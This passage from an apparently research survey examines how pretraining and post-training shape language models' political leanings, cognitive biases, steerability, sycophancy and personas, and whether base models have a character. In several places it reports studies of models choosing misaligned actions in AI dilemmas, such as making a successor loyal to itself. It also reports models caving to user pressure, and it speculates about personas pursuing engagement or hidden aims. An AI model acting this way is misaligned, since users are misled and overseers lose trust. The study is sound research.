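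Preference training can change a model's stance if the data favor a particular one. The ranking of the three algorithms is less certain. Bhatia and colleagues attribute it to the algorithms' objectives, such as the KL penalty that keeps PPO near its starting point. But they trained DPO at 20 times the learning rate of the other two, which could explain much of the difference.

### Reconciling the stages

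Ceron and colleagues conclude that models' stances already match their training text after pretraining, while Bhatia and colleagues call SFT the dominant source of a model's values. These conclusions conflict less than they seem to because the tests differ. Ceron's test asked models to agree or disagree with statements, so the scores mainly record which side a model tends to take. Bhatia's test used open questions that allowed a model to take no side, and much of the change from training on WildChat was in how often it did so. A model could therefore keep the same leaning throughout training but express it far less often.

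On this reading, pretraining text determines much of the direction of a model's leanings, and SFT data largely determine how readily the model expresses them. The Alpaca result is consistent with this, since fine-tuning on Alpaca strengthened support for immigration, which most models in Ceron's study already favoured. But this is a conjecture, because nobody seems to have run both tests on the same checkpoints, and Bhatia and colleagues did not examine pretraining text.

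The figure of 4.46 for the DPO data's left lean is weaker evidence of the data's effect on the model than it appears. DPO responds only to differences between the preferred and rejected responses, so if both lean left to the same degree, the dataset can be full of left-leaning text without pushing the model further left. It would be more useful to know how often the two responses take different sides, and which side the preferred response takes when they do.

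Direct evidence about pretraining would require training the same model on corpora with different political content. Xu and colleagues note that earlier researchers have continued pretraining on partisan text, but this tests the effect of text added later, not of the original corpus.

### A shifted default and a lost ability

These tests all measure how a model answers when nobody tells it which view to take. An assistant that favours one side by default may still be able to argue for the other. In the invented town survey, the post-trained model answered "Yes" to banning cars 90% of the time, but that figure doesn't show whether it could write a convincing letter from a shopkeeper who objects.

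Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, separate the two problems. They call a concentration of ordinary answers on one perspective "default collapse", and a declining ability to adopt a perspective on request "steerability loss". For two opposing views A and B, a test of the default measures

P(A | question)

while a test of steerability needs both

P(A | question, instruction to follow A) and P(B | question, instruction to follow B)

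The first probability can be 0.99 while the other two are also 0.99. The developer may even want a narrow default, so whether it is a distortion depends on the reference. A model that can no longer follow a reasonable instruction is harder to justify.

Dierking and colleagues tested the effects of one-sided training using everyday dilemmas with two defensible answers, such as whether to plan a trip in detail or leave it open. The dilemmas cover six cultural dimensions, including individualism versus collectivism. For each dimension, the researchers trained one copy of a model towards each side, then tested it on new questions, including some about work and family, subjects they had left out of training. They counted a question as steerable only if the model followed instructions for both sides, because a model that always gave its trained answer would match one of the instructions by accident.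 They also measured recognition by describing a view and asking the model which of the two answers expressed it.

The table shows results for Llama 3.1, averaged over the 12 training runs. The last column is for models trained further on recognition questions only.

| Share of new questions | Before | After one-sided SFT | After recognition training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses the trained side by default | 50% | 100% | 90% |
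| Follows instructions for both sides | 88% | 0.9% | 95% |
| Recognizes the answers for both sides | 76% | 11% | 94% |

Recognition training restored the ability to follow instructions but left the default mostly in place, so a shifted default does not necessarily mean the model has lost an ability. When GPT-4.1 mini was trained with DPO, the default collapsed almost completely at every setting of β, but the ability to follow instructions varied. The model followed instructions for both sides on more than 80% of questions when β was 2 and on less than 25% when β was 0.05, a difference that testing only default answers would have missed.

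Reward training also moved the default, which supports the view that preference data can change stances when the two responses differ in values. The trained side was the default on 52% of questions with the strongest KL penalty and 92% with the weakest. Disagreement among the people giving the preferences did not necessarily reduce this shift. At the weakest penalty, the figure was still 93% when the researchers reversed a quarter of the preferences, though it was 70% when they reversed 45%. These figures are rough because, after RLHF, the models typically put less than half of their probability on the two answer letters.

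Dierking and colleagues find that most failures to follow an instruction occur on questions where the model also fails to recognize the right answer. Outright refusal to comply explains only a small share. They avoid claiming that the loss of recognition causes the loss of steerability, and there is some reason to doubt that it does. The recognition test offers the same two answers as the training questions, so a model that has learned to always pick one of them would fail the test even if it could still tell the two views apart.

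The free-text results favour this simpler explanation. When asked to argue for the side opposed to its training, without answer options, Llama 3.1 still leaned toward that side. Its answers averaged 5.1 on a seven-point scale where 4 is neutral, down from 6.3 before training. Much of the understanding had therefore survived, even though the multiple-choice score was close to zero. A small number of updates on recognition questions is also unlikely to have rebuilt a lost ability.

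A smaller experiment on political survey questions fits the recognition account even less well. Before training, the Llama model followed instructions for both very liberal Democrats and very conservative Republicans on 46% of questions but recognized both groups' answers on only 13%. After one-sided SFT, steerability fell to 31% while recognition rose to 33%. The two abilities do not always decline together, so an evaluator should measure both.

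These experiments started from GPT-4.1 mini, which was already a post-trained assistant, so they don't compare a base model with its post-trained version. Real post-training also combines many aims instead of pushing one value to the limit. The experiments therefore show that one-sided post-training can cause steerability loss, but they don't measure how much of it ordinary assistants have. Dierking and colleagues cite evidence on released models from Taylor Sorensen and others, who found instruction-tuned models less steerable than their base models across a broad set of tasks.

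Dierking and colleagues also propose a way to keep the default from collapsing. The developer chooses a target distribution over perspectives, and training adds a penalty for departing from it. At the optimum, the share of each perspective is

P(s) = P_RLHF(s)^(1−a) × Q(s)^a / Z

where P_RLHF is the share that ordinary reward training would produce, Q is the target, Z makes the shares sum to 1, and a lies between 0 and 1 and grows with the penalty. If reward training would leave a 99/1 split and the target is 50/50, the result is about 91/9 with a = 0.5 and 61/39 with a = 0.9. Within each perspective, the model still favours the answers that score best. In two small trials, a practical version of the method moved the default on one cultural dimension closer to its target while the reward pushed another dimension to one side. The researchers have yet to test whether models trained this way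 remain steerable.

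## Swapping the fine-tuning data to find tendencies a base model does not show

People often accept an argument because its conclusion sounds true, even if it does not follow from the premises. Psychologists call this belief bias. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, looked for it in two open models, OLMo-7B and Google's T5-11B. On their scale, 0 means no bias, positive scores mean a human-like bias and negative scores mean the reverse. On logically valid arguments, OLMo scored 0.04 before fine-tuning and −0.32 after it, while T5 went from −0.03 to 0.50. Neither base score differed reliably from zero, so under a paired comparison the bias would be labeled "introduced" in both models. The obvious next step would be to search the fine-tuning data for the cause.

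That search might find nothing. The two models differed in their pretraining as well as their fine-tuning data, and either difference could explain why one score went down and the other went up. A base model may have a tendency that doesn't show until the model is fine-tuned to answer questions, and comparing each model with its own base can't rule this out.

### Cross-tuning

Itzhak and colleagues therefore also fine-tuned each base model on the other's data, a method they call cross-tuning. OLMo's original dataset was Tulu-2, a curated set of conversations between users and assistants. T5's was Flan, which combines more than 1,000 language tasks in the form of single instructions and answers. The two swapped combinations show whether the direction of a bias follows the base model or the data:

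| | Fine-tuned on Tulu-2 | Fine-tuned on Flan |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo | Negative (already known) | Negative if the base model decides, positive if the data decide |
| T5 | Positive if the base model decides, negative if the data decide | Positive (already known) |

Any other result would mean that the two causes interact or that noise hides them. To measure the noise, the researchers trained each combination with three random seeds, which change the order of the examples and the starting values of the trainable weights. These are the average belief-bias scores of the 12 models, with the individual seeds in brackets:

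| | Fine-tuned on Tulu-2 | Fine-tuned on Flan |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo | −0.20 (−0.14, −0.26, −0.20) | −0.23 (−0.31, −0.31, −0.06) |
| T5 | 0.08 (0.09, 0.10, 0.06) | 0.10 (0.09, 0.11, 0.11) |

The direction of this bias depends on which base model is used. Changing the dataset moved the average by at most 0.03, while changing the base model moved it by about 0.3. All six OLMo models scored below zero, and all six T5 models scored above zero.

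The original Flan-T5 had a bias score of 0.50, five times that of the new T5 models trained on Flan. Most of the original model's bias came from something in its fine-tuning that the experiment did not reproduce.

The other bias the researchers chose for its opposite trends was the certainty effect, a preference for a sure outcome over a gamble that is worth more on average. The result for this bias is much less clear. OLMo's three Tulu-2 runs scored −0.15, −0.02 and 0.16, so the seed alone could change the sign of the score.

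### Thirty-two biases at once

The other 30 biases came from an existing test set built around management decisions. Each test compares a neutral control prompt with a treatment prompt that adds something that might bias the answer. In the anchoring test, for example, the control prompt asks what share of a budget to allocate, while the treatment prompt first asks whether the model intends to allocate more than 74%. The score is the difference between the two answers divided by the larger one, with the sign set so that a human-like shift is positive. If the answer rises from 50% to 70%, the score is 20/70, or 0.29. For the two biases described above, the score is the share of treatment prompts that receive a chosen answer minus the share of control prompts that do.

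Bias scores varied widely between seeds. The published results imply an average standard deviation of 0.08 to 0.13 per bias, depending on the combination, while accuracy on the MMLU exam questions varied by only about 0.01. In the test for status-quo bias, a preference for leaving things as they are, OLMo's Tulu-2 runs scored −0.53, −0.44 and 0.27, so anyone who had trained only one of them could have reported a strong bias in either direction.

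To compare whole patterns, Itzhak and colleagues treated each model's 32 scores as a point in a 32-dimensional space and asked which models lay close together. Their main measure was the silhouette score. For each model it takes

(b − a) / max(a, b)

where a is the average distance to models in the same group and b is the average distance to models in the other group. The average over all models is 1 for perfectly tight groups and about 0 if the grouping means nothing. Grouping by base model gave 0.104, grouping by dataset 0.028 and random grouping 0.014. Only the grouping by base model beat at least 95% of random relabellings. In a more detailed comparison, with about 6,000 scores per model for individual scenarios, the figures were 0.066 for base models and 0.034 for datasets, and both passed this test.

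### Does pretraining dominate?

Itzhak and colleagues conclude that pretraining is the main source of these biases and that fine-tuning data make only minor adjustments. The clustering supports a weaker claim. The silhouette score of 0.104 is low, and models with the same base were on average only 11% closer than models with different bases. Clustering also measures how similar the bias patterns are, not how much pretraining and fine-tuning data each contribute to them.

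As a rough estimate from the published averages, the two base models differ by about 0.10 on the average bias when averaged over both datasets, and the two datasets differ by about 0.07 when averaged over both base models. Seed noise alone would produce differences of roughly 0.05, so neither figure is far above noise. The base model made the larger difference for 18 of the 32 biases and the dataset for 13, with one tie. Loss aversion, for example, seems to follow the data. It averaged 0.19 and 0.17 in the models trained on Tulu-2, compared with −0.09 and −0.02 in those trained on Flan. But this example is uncertain, because the original OLMo assistant, also trained on Tulu-2, scored −0.02. Some of the 32 biases would also show such a pattern by chance.

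The fine-tuning method may also have understated the data's influence relative to the base model's. To save computing power, the researchers used low-rank adapters, which leave the original weights fixed and train a much smaller set of added ones. They also cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000. Both choices limit how far fine-tuning can move a model. The new models' average scores correlated with those of the original assistants at only 0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5. In-group bias was 0.90 in the original Flan-T5 but averaged 0.19 in its three replacements.

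"Pretraining" here covers more than the training text, because OLMo and T5 also differ in architecture and training task. T5 has separate parts for reading the input and writing the answer, and its pretraining consisted largely of filling in missing passages. With only two base models, the experiment can't show which of these differences matters.

A check on six assistants that other teams had made from Llama 2 and Mistral removes some of these worries. The two base models have similar architectures, and the fine-tuning changed all of their weights. Grouping by base model again worked better than grouping by dataset, with silhouette scores of 0.096 and 0.014. But there are only ten ways to divide six models into two groups of three, so even a perfect grouping could not have passed the 95% test. The effects of base model and dataset were also not fully separated, because two of the three Llama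 models had been trained on ShareGPT and two of the three Mistral models on Tulu-2.

### When "planted" and "introduced" are both true

A latent distortion is a tendency fixed in pretraining that appears in behaviour only after fine-tuning. OLMo's belief bias is a plausible example. It is correctly classified as "introduced" because it first appeared in behaviour after fine-tuning. But it may also have originated in pretraining, because replacing the fine-tuning data left its direction unchanged, while replacing the base model reversed it. As when a reward multiplies a tendency the base model already has, there is no unique way to divide the result between the two stages.

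If the fine-tuning data isn't swapped, a bias that came entirely from that data could also explain the scores of the base model and its fine-tuned version. Calling a distortion latent therefore requires evidence from beyond that pair of models, preferably from several datasets and several base models.

The base models' bias scores may also be zero because the models were answering almost at random. On MMLU, where guessing gets 25%, the OLMo base model scored 28.6% and T5 scored 23.0%. A model that answers at random gives the same average answer to treatment and control prompts, so its bias score is zero whatever tendencies it has. Some tendencies that look latent may therefore be ones the test could not measure, and solved examples in the prompt might have revealed them without any fine-tuning.

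### Changing the pretraining text

Itzhak and colleagues considered pretraining the same architecture on different text but rejected the idea as too expensive. Two later studies did something similar.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained 6.9-billion-parameter models that differed only in their pretraining text about AI systems. They tested the models on questions that each described a dilemma for an AI, such as whether to make its successor loyal to its developers or to itself. The base model trained on ordinary web text chose the misaligned action 45% of the time. Adding synthetic documents about well-behaved AIs, which made up about 1% of the training data, lowered this to 9%, while adding documents about misbehaving AIs raised it to 51%.

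All the models then received identical SFT and DPO. With a system prompt to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model chose the misaligned action 34% of the time and the model trained on text about well-behaved AIs chose it 9% of the time. The difference had shrunk from 36 points to 25. The model trained on text about misbehaving AIs now chose the misaligned action less often than the ordinary model, although it had chosen it most often before post-training. So pretraining can have a lasting effect in the opposite direction from the one measured in the base model.

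These differences were visible in the base models. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) found a difference that was not visible even after SFT. They made six copies of a partly trained OLMo-2 model with 1 billion parameters and finished pretraining each copy on 500 million tokens of a different kind of text. They then gave all six the same SFT, which taught them to refuse harmful requests, and the same DPO on general helpfulness data.

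After SFT, the copies were within about a point of one another on refusals, instruction following and general ability. DPO then cut refusals by 32.2 percentage points in the copy that had finished on web text, and by 24.0 in the copy that had finished on discussions of harmful requests and how to answer them. The gap was larger with reinforcement learning on arithmetic, which cut refusals by 16.9 points in the first copy and 6.1 in the second, although both learned the arithmetic equally well.

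This is the cleanest demonstration of a latent effect so far, because the architecture and all later training were the same and the result held across three seeds. Pretraining determined how easily the model would lose a habit, rather than the habit itself. The effect also depended on timing. It largely vanished when web text followed the safety text, and it was close to zero when the 500 million tokens came after 4 trillion others. A developer's full pretraining run may therefore produce a much smaller effect of this kind.

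### Newer models and newer data

Nobody seems to have repeated the full cross-tuning experiment on current models. The closest results concern sycophancy, and there the post-training data matter more. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) began with OLMo 3's SFT checkpoint, which gave up a correct answer under pressure in 12% of cases. They applied DPO with preferred responses from a large Qwen3 model and rejected ones from a far less sycophantic small Qwen3 model. The rate rose to 35%, but fell to 0.6% when they swapped the labels.

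They then swapped preference data between models. Tülu 3's original preference data had slightly lowered its sycophancy, but data made by the OLMo 3 method more than doubled it. This helps explain why Yang and colleagues found that preference training reduced sycophancy in one of these model families and increased it in the other. The data contained no explicit examples of a model giving in to a user, so reading it would not have revealed the cause.

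Which questions make a model sycophantic also depends mostly on post-training. Huang and Cai found that the base model, like sibling models, poorly predicts which questions a model is vulnerable on. They used earlier checkpoints to predict how strongly pressure would affect six finished models on each question, after accounting for how the earlier checkpoint answered without pressure. The model's own DPO checkpoint removed 85% to 98% of the remaining error, and the base model removed at most 15%. In the RL-Zero versions of OLMo 3, which skipped SFT, the base model removed 33% to 94% on a similar measure. SFT therefore seems to overwrite the base model's pattern. This does not directly contradict the cognitive-bias results, because Huang and Cai compared questions within one behaviour, and their control may have removed part of what the models inherited.

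The base model and the fine-tuning data can also interact. *How do datasets, developers, and models affect biases in a low-resourced language?* (2025) fine-tuned several pretrained models to judge sentiment in Bengali text. Fine-tuning on one dataset biased a multilingual model towards Indian identities and a Bengali model towards Bangladeshi ones. The bias therefore can't be attributed to the base model or the dataset alone.

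Some habits may come from pretraining more than others. Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, asked the Olmo 3 checkpoints to make 4,442 arbitrary choices, such as naming a random butterfly. They called a repeated answer deep if it usually returned when the same choice arose in everyday situations, such as decorating a birthday invitation, and shallow if it did not. Deep biases appeared on 9.8% of prompts in the base model and 12.6% after all post-training, while shallow ones rose from 8.0% to 38.9%. Among the SFT model's most persistent answers, 62% matched the base model's favourite, compared with 21% of the least persistent. More than a third of even the most persistent answers were therefore new, although the total for deep biases stayed fairly stable.

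### Looking inside the base model

If a tendency is latent, the base model's activations might reveal it. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (Gupta, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a base model's activations separate questions on which a misleading cue changed the post-trained model's answer from questions on which it did not. Both models received the same prompts. The table gives the AUROC, for which 0.50 is chance. As a control, the paper repeats the test without the cue, because the questions on which the answer changed might simply be harder.

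| Cue (average of four model families) | Post-trained | Base, with cue | Base, without cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user suggests an answer | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0.54 |
| Five other cues, such as wrong examples | 0.73 | 0.54 | 0.52 |

The base models contained a clear trace of the later response to a user's suggestion, but almost no trace of the responses to the other cues. In OLMo-2, the only model line with results for every stage, the share of known answers that a cue could overturn rose sharply at SFT, from 5.3% to 57.7%. The fifth family, Qwen2.5, was an exception. Its base model already followed the cues about as often as its assistant did, possibly because its developers had used earlier Qwen assistants to filter and generate pretraining data.

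*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) found that internal directions for traits such as sycophancy form within the first 0.22% of OLMo 3's pretraining. Adding these early directions to the post-trained model's activations still changes its behaviour. But a model needs some representation of flattery to predict text about flatterers, so the direction alone doesn't show that the model tends to flatter.

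A weak trace doesn't rule out a latent tendency either. Gupta and colleagues looked only at the activations just before a one-letter answer, and a tendency could lie in how the weights respond to further training, as it apparently did in Lu's experiment. Testing for that means training copies of the base model on several datasets, with several seeds each, and seeing what the copies have in common.

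## Whether a base model has a character of its own

Base models already have leanings. They rarely pick the ends of a number range, for example, and the ones researchers have tested on policy questions lean left. A habit like this is evidence of character, in the sense defined at the start, only if the training text, fitting error and the prompt can't explain it. Nobody seems to have ruled out all three explanations for any habit.

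### What the inference needs

For a question that comes up often in the corpus, the gap between a base model and a reference has two parts:

log( model / reference ) = log( model / corpus ) + log( corpus / reference )

where each name stands for the probability of the same answer. In the town survey, the base model's excess on "Yes" relative to the townspeople is 0.44. The corpus accounts for 0.41 of this, which is inherited skew, and the model's departure from its corpus accounts for 0.03. A character would have to show up in that departure, alongside ordinary fitting errors. It could also appear on prompts unlike anything in the corpus, where the training text doesn't settle the answer and many different models would fit that text equally well.

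To infer a character from a distortion, researchers would need to show four things:

- The distortion is present in the base model. A paired comparison can test this, if the base checkpoint has not already trained on assistant text. A latent distortion would not show up here at all.
- The corpus does not account for it. The test is to count how similar contexts continue in the training text, or to train another model on text with different frequencies.
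- It does not shrink as the model fits its text better. The test is to compare model sizes, amounts of training and random seeds.
- It holds across prompts and speakers. The test is to vary the wording and the person whom the prompt presents as the writer.

Comparisons across random seeds are harder to interpret than comparisons across model sizes. If ten training runs on the same text produce the same tendency, the shared text or architecture probably caused it, but if each run produces a different tendency, the differences come from randomness in training. Such a tendency could still amount to a character specific to one model, but only tests with varied prompts could distinguish it from noise.

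The test with different speakers also needs some care. Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, define a persona as the characteristics that persist across documents from one speaker. A model's own character would have to persist across speakers. Suppose that letters about the car ban continue with "Yes" 20% of the time when a shopkeeper wrote them and 90% of the time when a cyclist did, and that two models predict the following:

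| Writer in the prompt | Corpus | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopkeeper | 20% | 30% | 30% |
| Cyclist | 90% | 94% | 84% |

In log-odds, model A is about 0.54 too high for both writers. It leans towards the ban whoever is writing, as a model with a character might. Model B is 0.54 too high for the shopkeeper and 0.54 too low for the cyclist, because it uses the information about the writer too little. Researchers who tested only shopkeepers could not tell the two models apart. A model that did not use this information at all would give the same answer for every writer and look very consistent, so researchers have to compare a model's answers with the corpus for each kind of writer.

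### Fitting errors that persist

A distortion that persists as a model fits its data better may look like character, so it helps to know how long ordinary errors last. Early evidence comes from a 2022 artificial-language experiment by LeBrun and colleagues. The models underestimated the probabilities of rare sentences, even though most had the same type of architecture as the network that defined the language, which should have made the task easy. After about five passes over its training sentences, one model had learned their probabilities almost perfectly but still underestimated those of unseen sentences. Fresh data helped at first, but the improvement levelled off during a run of 30 million sentences.

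If models treat short answers the same way, a base model will give minority answers less probability than their share of the corpus, and the majority answer will look too popular after normalizing over the valid answers. Exaggerating the corpus's majority view is therefore weak evidence that a base model has a character of its own. A lean against that majority would be harder to explain as a poor fit to the corpus.

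More text does help with rare words. *LongTail-Swap* (2025) reports that models trained on 100 million words handled rare words better than models of the same size trained on 10 million, even when a word had occurred equally often in both training sets. But both sets are tiny by current standards.

Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, measured a different error in 19 base models with 410 million to 72 billion parameters. If a model matched human text exactly, its average loss on its own text would equal its average loss on human text. They gave each model the start of a Wikipedia article, a story or a program and had it write the rest. As the text went on, the loss per token stayed flat or fell slightly on human continuations but kept rising on the models' own, because every token a model generates becomes part of its input, so small errors accumulate.

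For prose, larger models were not much better. The error was roughly proportional to model size raised to a power k. In the newer model families, k was about −0.13 for articles and stories, so a model with 72 billion parameters would have about half the error of one with 0.5 billion. For code, k was about −0.35, so the larger model would have less than a fifth of the smaller one's error. In the older families, k was about zero for prose, so size made almost no difference.

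Cao and colleagues explain this with a simple model of rare words. Suppose that the word at rank i in a frequency list has a frequency proportional to 1/i^α, and that a language model goes off course whenever it generates a word it met only once in training. With m words of training text, the chance of generating such a word is proportional to

m^(1/α − 1)

In prose, α is close to 1, so the exponent is close to 0. A larger corpus adds new rare words almost as fast as it makes the old ones familiar. In code, α is about 1.5 and the exponent is −0.33, close to what they measured. They caution that three datasets are too few to establish the relationship.

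Factual errors may persist for a related reason. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) argues that even well-trained base models can be expected to make certain errors because training fits them to a distribution of text.

Comparing model sizes can therefore provide evidence that a base model lacks a character, but can't establish that it has one. A distortion that shrinks with better fitting was probably a fitting error, but one that persists may be a fitting error too. The direction of the distortion is more informative, because a character should push text towards particular views or traits. The drift that Cao and colleagues measured makes text more random instead.

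### Three candidates

Endpoint avoidance, the left lean on policy and the poor recovery of group differences all appear in base models. The table shows how well each meets the other three conditions.

| Distortion | Corpus does not explain it | Survives better fitting | Holds across prompts and speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding the ends of a number range | Untested, but human habits may explain it | Untested | Untested |
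| Leaning left on policy | Fails, at least for the direction | Untested | Tested for wording, not for speakers |
| Missing differences between groups | Untested | Untested in large base models | Doubtful |

Endpoint avoidance is the least settled case. People also avoid the ends of a range, so the corpus is a likely source, but nobody seems to have counted how requests for a random number continue in a training corpus. Ansari's single prompt can't settle the question either. A better test, similar to janus's die-roll prompts, would present the number as a line in the log of a random-number program. The numbers in such a log should be close to uniformly distributed, so if a base model still avoided 1 and 100, it would be harder to attribute this to human habits.

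The political lean of base models doesn't establish that they have a character of their own. The pretraining corpora that Ceron and colleagues examined all lean left, so a base model that fits its corpus well should too. Since these corpora resemble one another, finding the same lean in models from several developers adds little evidence. To establish character, researchers would have to show that a base model leans further left than its corpus, and does so even when the prompt presents a conservative writer. The published results can't show this because the scores for models and text are not on a common scale.

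A disposition pulls answers in some direction, so missing the differences between groups would be an odd sign of character. These base models often failed to predict which of two groups was more likely to give an answer, which is closer to model B's weakness in the example above. The prompt may also explain some of the failure, since GPT-4o did better when the wording varied. The failure could still mislead anyone who tests base models of this size with different speakers, because a model that barely responds to the description of a speaker will seem to have stable opinions.

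### Simulators and selected personas

In 2022, janus gave an early version of the pure-predictor account, describing models like GPT as simulators. A simulator is like a set of physical laws, which can govern people with opposite aims without favouring either. On this view, a base model portrays characters but has no character of its own, and it may stop portraying one when the scene changes. Janus also noted that pretraining gives a model no direct incentive to steer the text anywhere, because its predictions never affect the text it receives next.

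The simulator view leaves no room for a hidden actor either. A commenter on the forum post *llms cannot usefully be moral patients* objected to a reading of the view that put an alien creature behind the characters, and quoted janus's point that GPT roleplays without being a roleplayer.

The argument from training shows what pretraining rewards, but a trained network may not do exactly what was rewarded. The argument is strongest for a model that fits its training text perfectly. Real models make fitting errors, so they could have a disposition of their own, though the errors give no reason to expect one.

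Marks and colleagues build on the simulator view with their persona selection model, in which pretraining teaches a network to simulate many personas and post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. They leave open whether the Assistant is the only source of goals in the post-trained model. The possibilities they consider range from the neutral simulation engine described earlier to the masked creature with aims of its own.

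They also discuss possibilities in between. Post-training might add a simple mechanism that switches to whichever persona keeps the user talking longest, so the system would pursue engagement even if no persona wanted it. Another human-like persona might be playing the Assistant and distorting the part for its own purposes. Or the network might be telling a story in which a helpful assistant becomes corrupted, even though the Assistant doesn't plan to.

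Most of these possibilities concern post-trained models. Marks and colleagues treat base models as pure predictors, and in a footnote they set aside the idea that a base model is already an agent. Most of their evidence is therefore about where the assistant's character comes from, not whether the base model had one.

One of their experiments does compare a post-trained model with its own base model. In the prompt, a user tells an AI to do one of two tasks depending on a coin flip, such as working out a dice probability on heads or writing a program to poison a city's water supply on tails. The text stops just before the result. The next word is part of the user's message, so the assistant's preferences should not affect it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 nevertheless continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 variants, it consistently favoured the outcome that led to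 the task it preferred, while its base model usually stayed near 50%.

This is a good test of whether a disposition extends beyond one speaker's lines, and the base model showed no such disposition. But the researchers chose the tasks based on the post-trained model's preferences, and a base model with different preferences could look neutral on them. The experiment is evidence against a general aversion to harmful requests in this base model, but not against every kind of character.

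The essay *On the functional self of LLMs* also looks for character mainly in post-trained models. It defines a "functional self" as a persistent cluster of values, preferences and tendencies, distinct from both the trained assistant and any prompted role. It argues that a base model has no reason to identify with any one of the people and processes that produced its training text. Post-training might then give the model a self distinct from the assistant, one identical to it, or no consistent self.

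The essay suggests measuring how much fine-tuning it takes to remove a trait, on the hypothesis that the traits hardest to remove are the most central. Researchers could try this on base models too. However, a habit that runs through the whole training corpus would probably also be hard to remove, so the test might not distinguish character from skew inherited from the corpus.

Some people who talk with base models report that the models show personas by default. In one online exchange, a user of GPT-J, an older open model, described it as an impersonal language machine whose output might contain one voice, several or none. Another participant replied that base models appear to have personas by default and that the impersonal manner comes from training. They disagreed partly because the second person meant that human-sounding text always comes with some persona, while the first understood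 this as a claim that one dominant persona underlies all the text. The simulator view already predicts that human-sounding text comes with some persona. A dominant persona would be evidence of character if it appeared in a base model trained without assistant text, but anecdotes are poor evidence for one because the opening of a conversation can set the voice that follows.

Minder and colleagues planted a persona during pretraining. They had another model write short first-person reflections based on a constitution, and inserted them into about 10% of the training documents, each after a special marker. The reflections added only about 0.55% to the training text. After post-training, models of up to 3 billion parameters followed the constitution better than models trained without the reflections, but the benefit shrank when the post-training data did not match the planted persona.

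Minder and colleagues describe pretraining as producing one persona among many, which post-training then has to attach to the assistant. This fits the persona selection model well but doesn't test it independently. The marker identified exactly when the planted persona was speaking, so there was little pressure for the model to extend that persona's values to other speakers.

### What persona directions show

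The internal evidence comes from directions in a network's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. To find a direction for evil, Moskvoretskii and colleagues had Olmo 3 base checkpoints continue descriptions of a character called Alex, who was malicious in some prompts and harmless in others. A second model removed continuations that were incoherent or out of character. They then computed

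direction = average activations for malicious Alex − average activations for harmless Alex

They did the same for sycophancy, rudeness and humour. Steering, which adds a direction to the activations during generation, should make the text show more of the trait.

The directions that appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining still steered the post-trained model, although their cosine similarity to the directions at the end of pretraining was only about 0.3, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. A replication on Apertus 8B gave broadly similar results.

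Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that pretraining sets the persona and post-training only adjusts its strength. Their evidence shows that the network can represent both a malicious and a harmless character and tell them apart, so the conclusion is reasonable if "persona" means the network's representation of a trait. It doesn't follow that the model has either character by default. The direction for maliciousness is the difference between two characters that the researchers asked for, and reversing its sign gives a direction for harmlessness. If the direction were evidence of a default character, the base model would have to be both malicious and harmless.

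The order in which the traits appeared also fits this reading. The direction for evil reached nearly its full effect after about 12 billion tokens, while humour barely emerged by the end of pretraining. The researchers' explanation is that malice is common online and simple to portray, whereas humour takes more skill with language. This is more plausible than the idea that Olmo 3 itself developed an evil character long before a humorous one.

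In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) compared the default assistant with 275 roles, including consultant, ghost and bard. They subtracted the average activations for the roles from the average for the assistant and called the resulting direction the Assistant Axis. Steering post-trained models away from the assistant along this axis made them more willing to take on other identities.

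Lu and colleagues then took the axis from post-trained versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B and applied it to the base models. They gave the models openings such as "My job is to" and "I would describe myself as", and collected 400 completions at each steering strength. With steering towards the assistant, the completions described more therapists, consultants and other supportive professionals, and fewer people with a religious purpose. The self-descriptions became more friendly, kind and helpful. Lu and colleagues infer that the assistant developed mainly from helpful human characters that the base model could already portray, and acquired other features, such as being an AI, in post-training.

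This supports the persona selection model's account of where the assistant comes from. It does not show that the base model was already a helpful consultant, because the researchers had to push it in a direction they had found in a different checkpoint. The researchers also found that the main dimensions separating the roles were nearly identical in the base and post-trained versions of Gemma, but the base model was processing responses that the post-trained model had written. This result therefore shows how the base model represents those characters, but not which ones it would produce.

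To find out whether a base model has a character, researchers would have to measure where it sits on such an axis, not only whether the axis exists. They could record its activations on ordinary text by many writers and check whether it represents all of them as, say, more agreeable than their words justify. They would again have to use the corpus as the baseline, because the average agreeableness of its writers would be a reasonable estimate for an unknown writer.

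### Personality tests and the default voice

Recent personality tests provide little evidence about base models. *Same Voice, Different Lab* (Krishna, Chadalavada and Jo, 2026) tested nine post-trained models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5. A system prompt offered each model two of 144 traits and told it to adopt one without revealing which. A judge then inferred the chosen trait from the response. The researchers ranked the traits for each model using 10,256 such choices. The rankings were similar, with an average rank correlation of 0.76 between models. Traits such as methodical and analytical ranked high for all nine models, while sycophantic ranked near the bottom.

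The study used the base version of GLM-4.5 Air only as the judge, so that model has no personality score. Krishna and colleagues chose a base model because they expected it to be relatively unbiased. That assumes it has no strong leanings of its own, which is the question here. Since the same model judged all nine, a tendency to label most answers "methodical" would also have made the nine rankings look more alike than they were.

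The test would be hard to run on a base model, which has not learned to follow a system prompt. Questionnaires have a similar problem. *The Personality Illusion* (2025) reports that post-trained models have more stable and coherent trait profiles, and for that reason its behavioural experiments used only post-trained models. The finding is consistent with post-training creating the stable character, but a base model's profile could also be unstable because the model handles questionnaires badly. Krishna and colleagues add that tests designed for people may not measure the same traits in language models, which tend to agree with whatever statement they are given.

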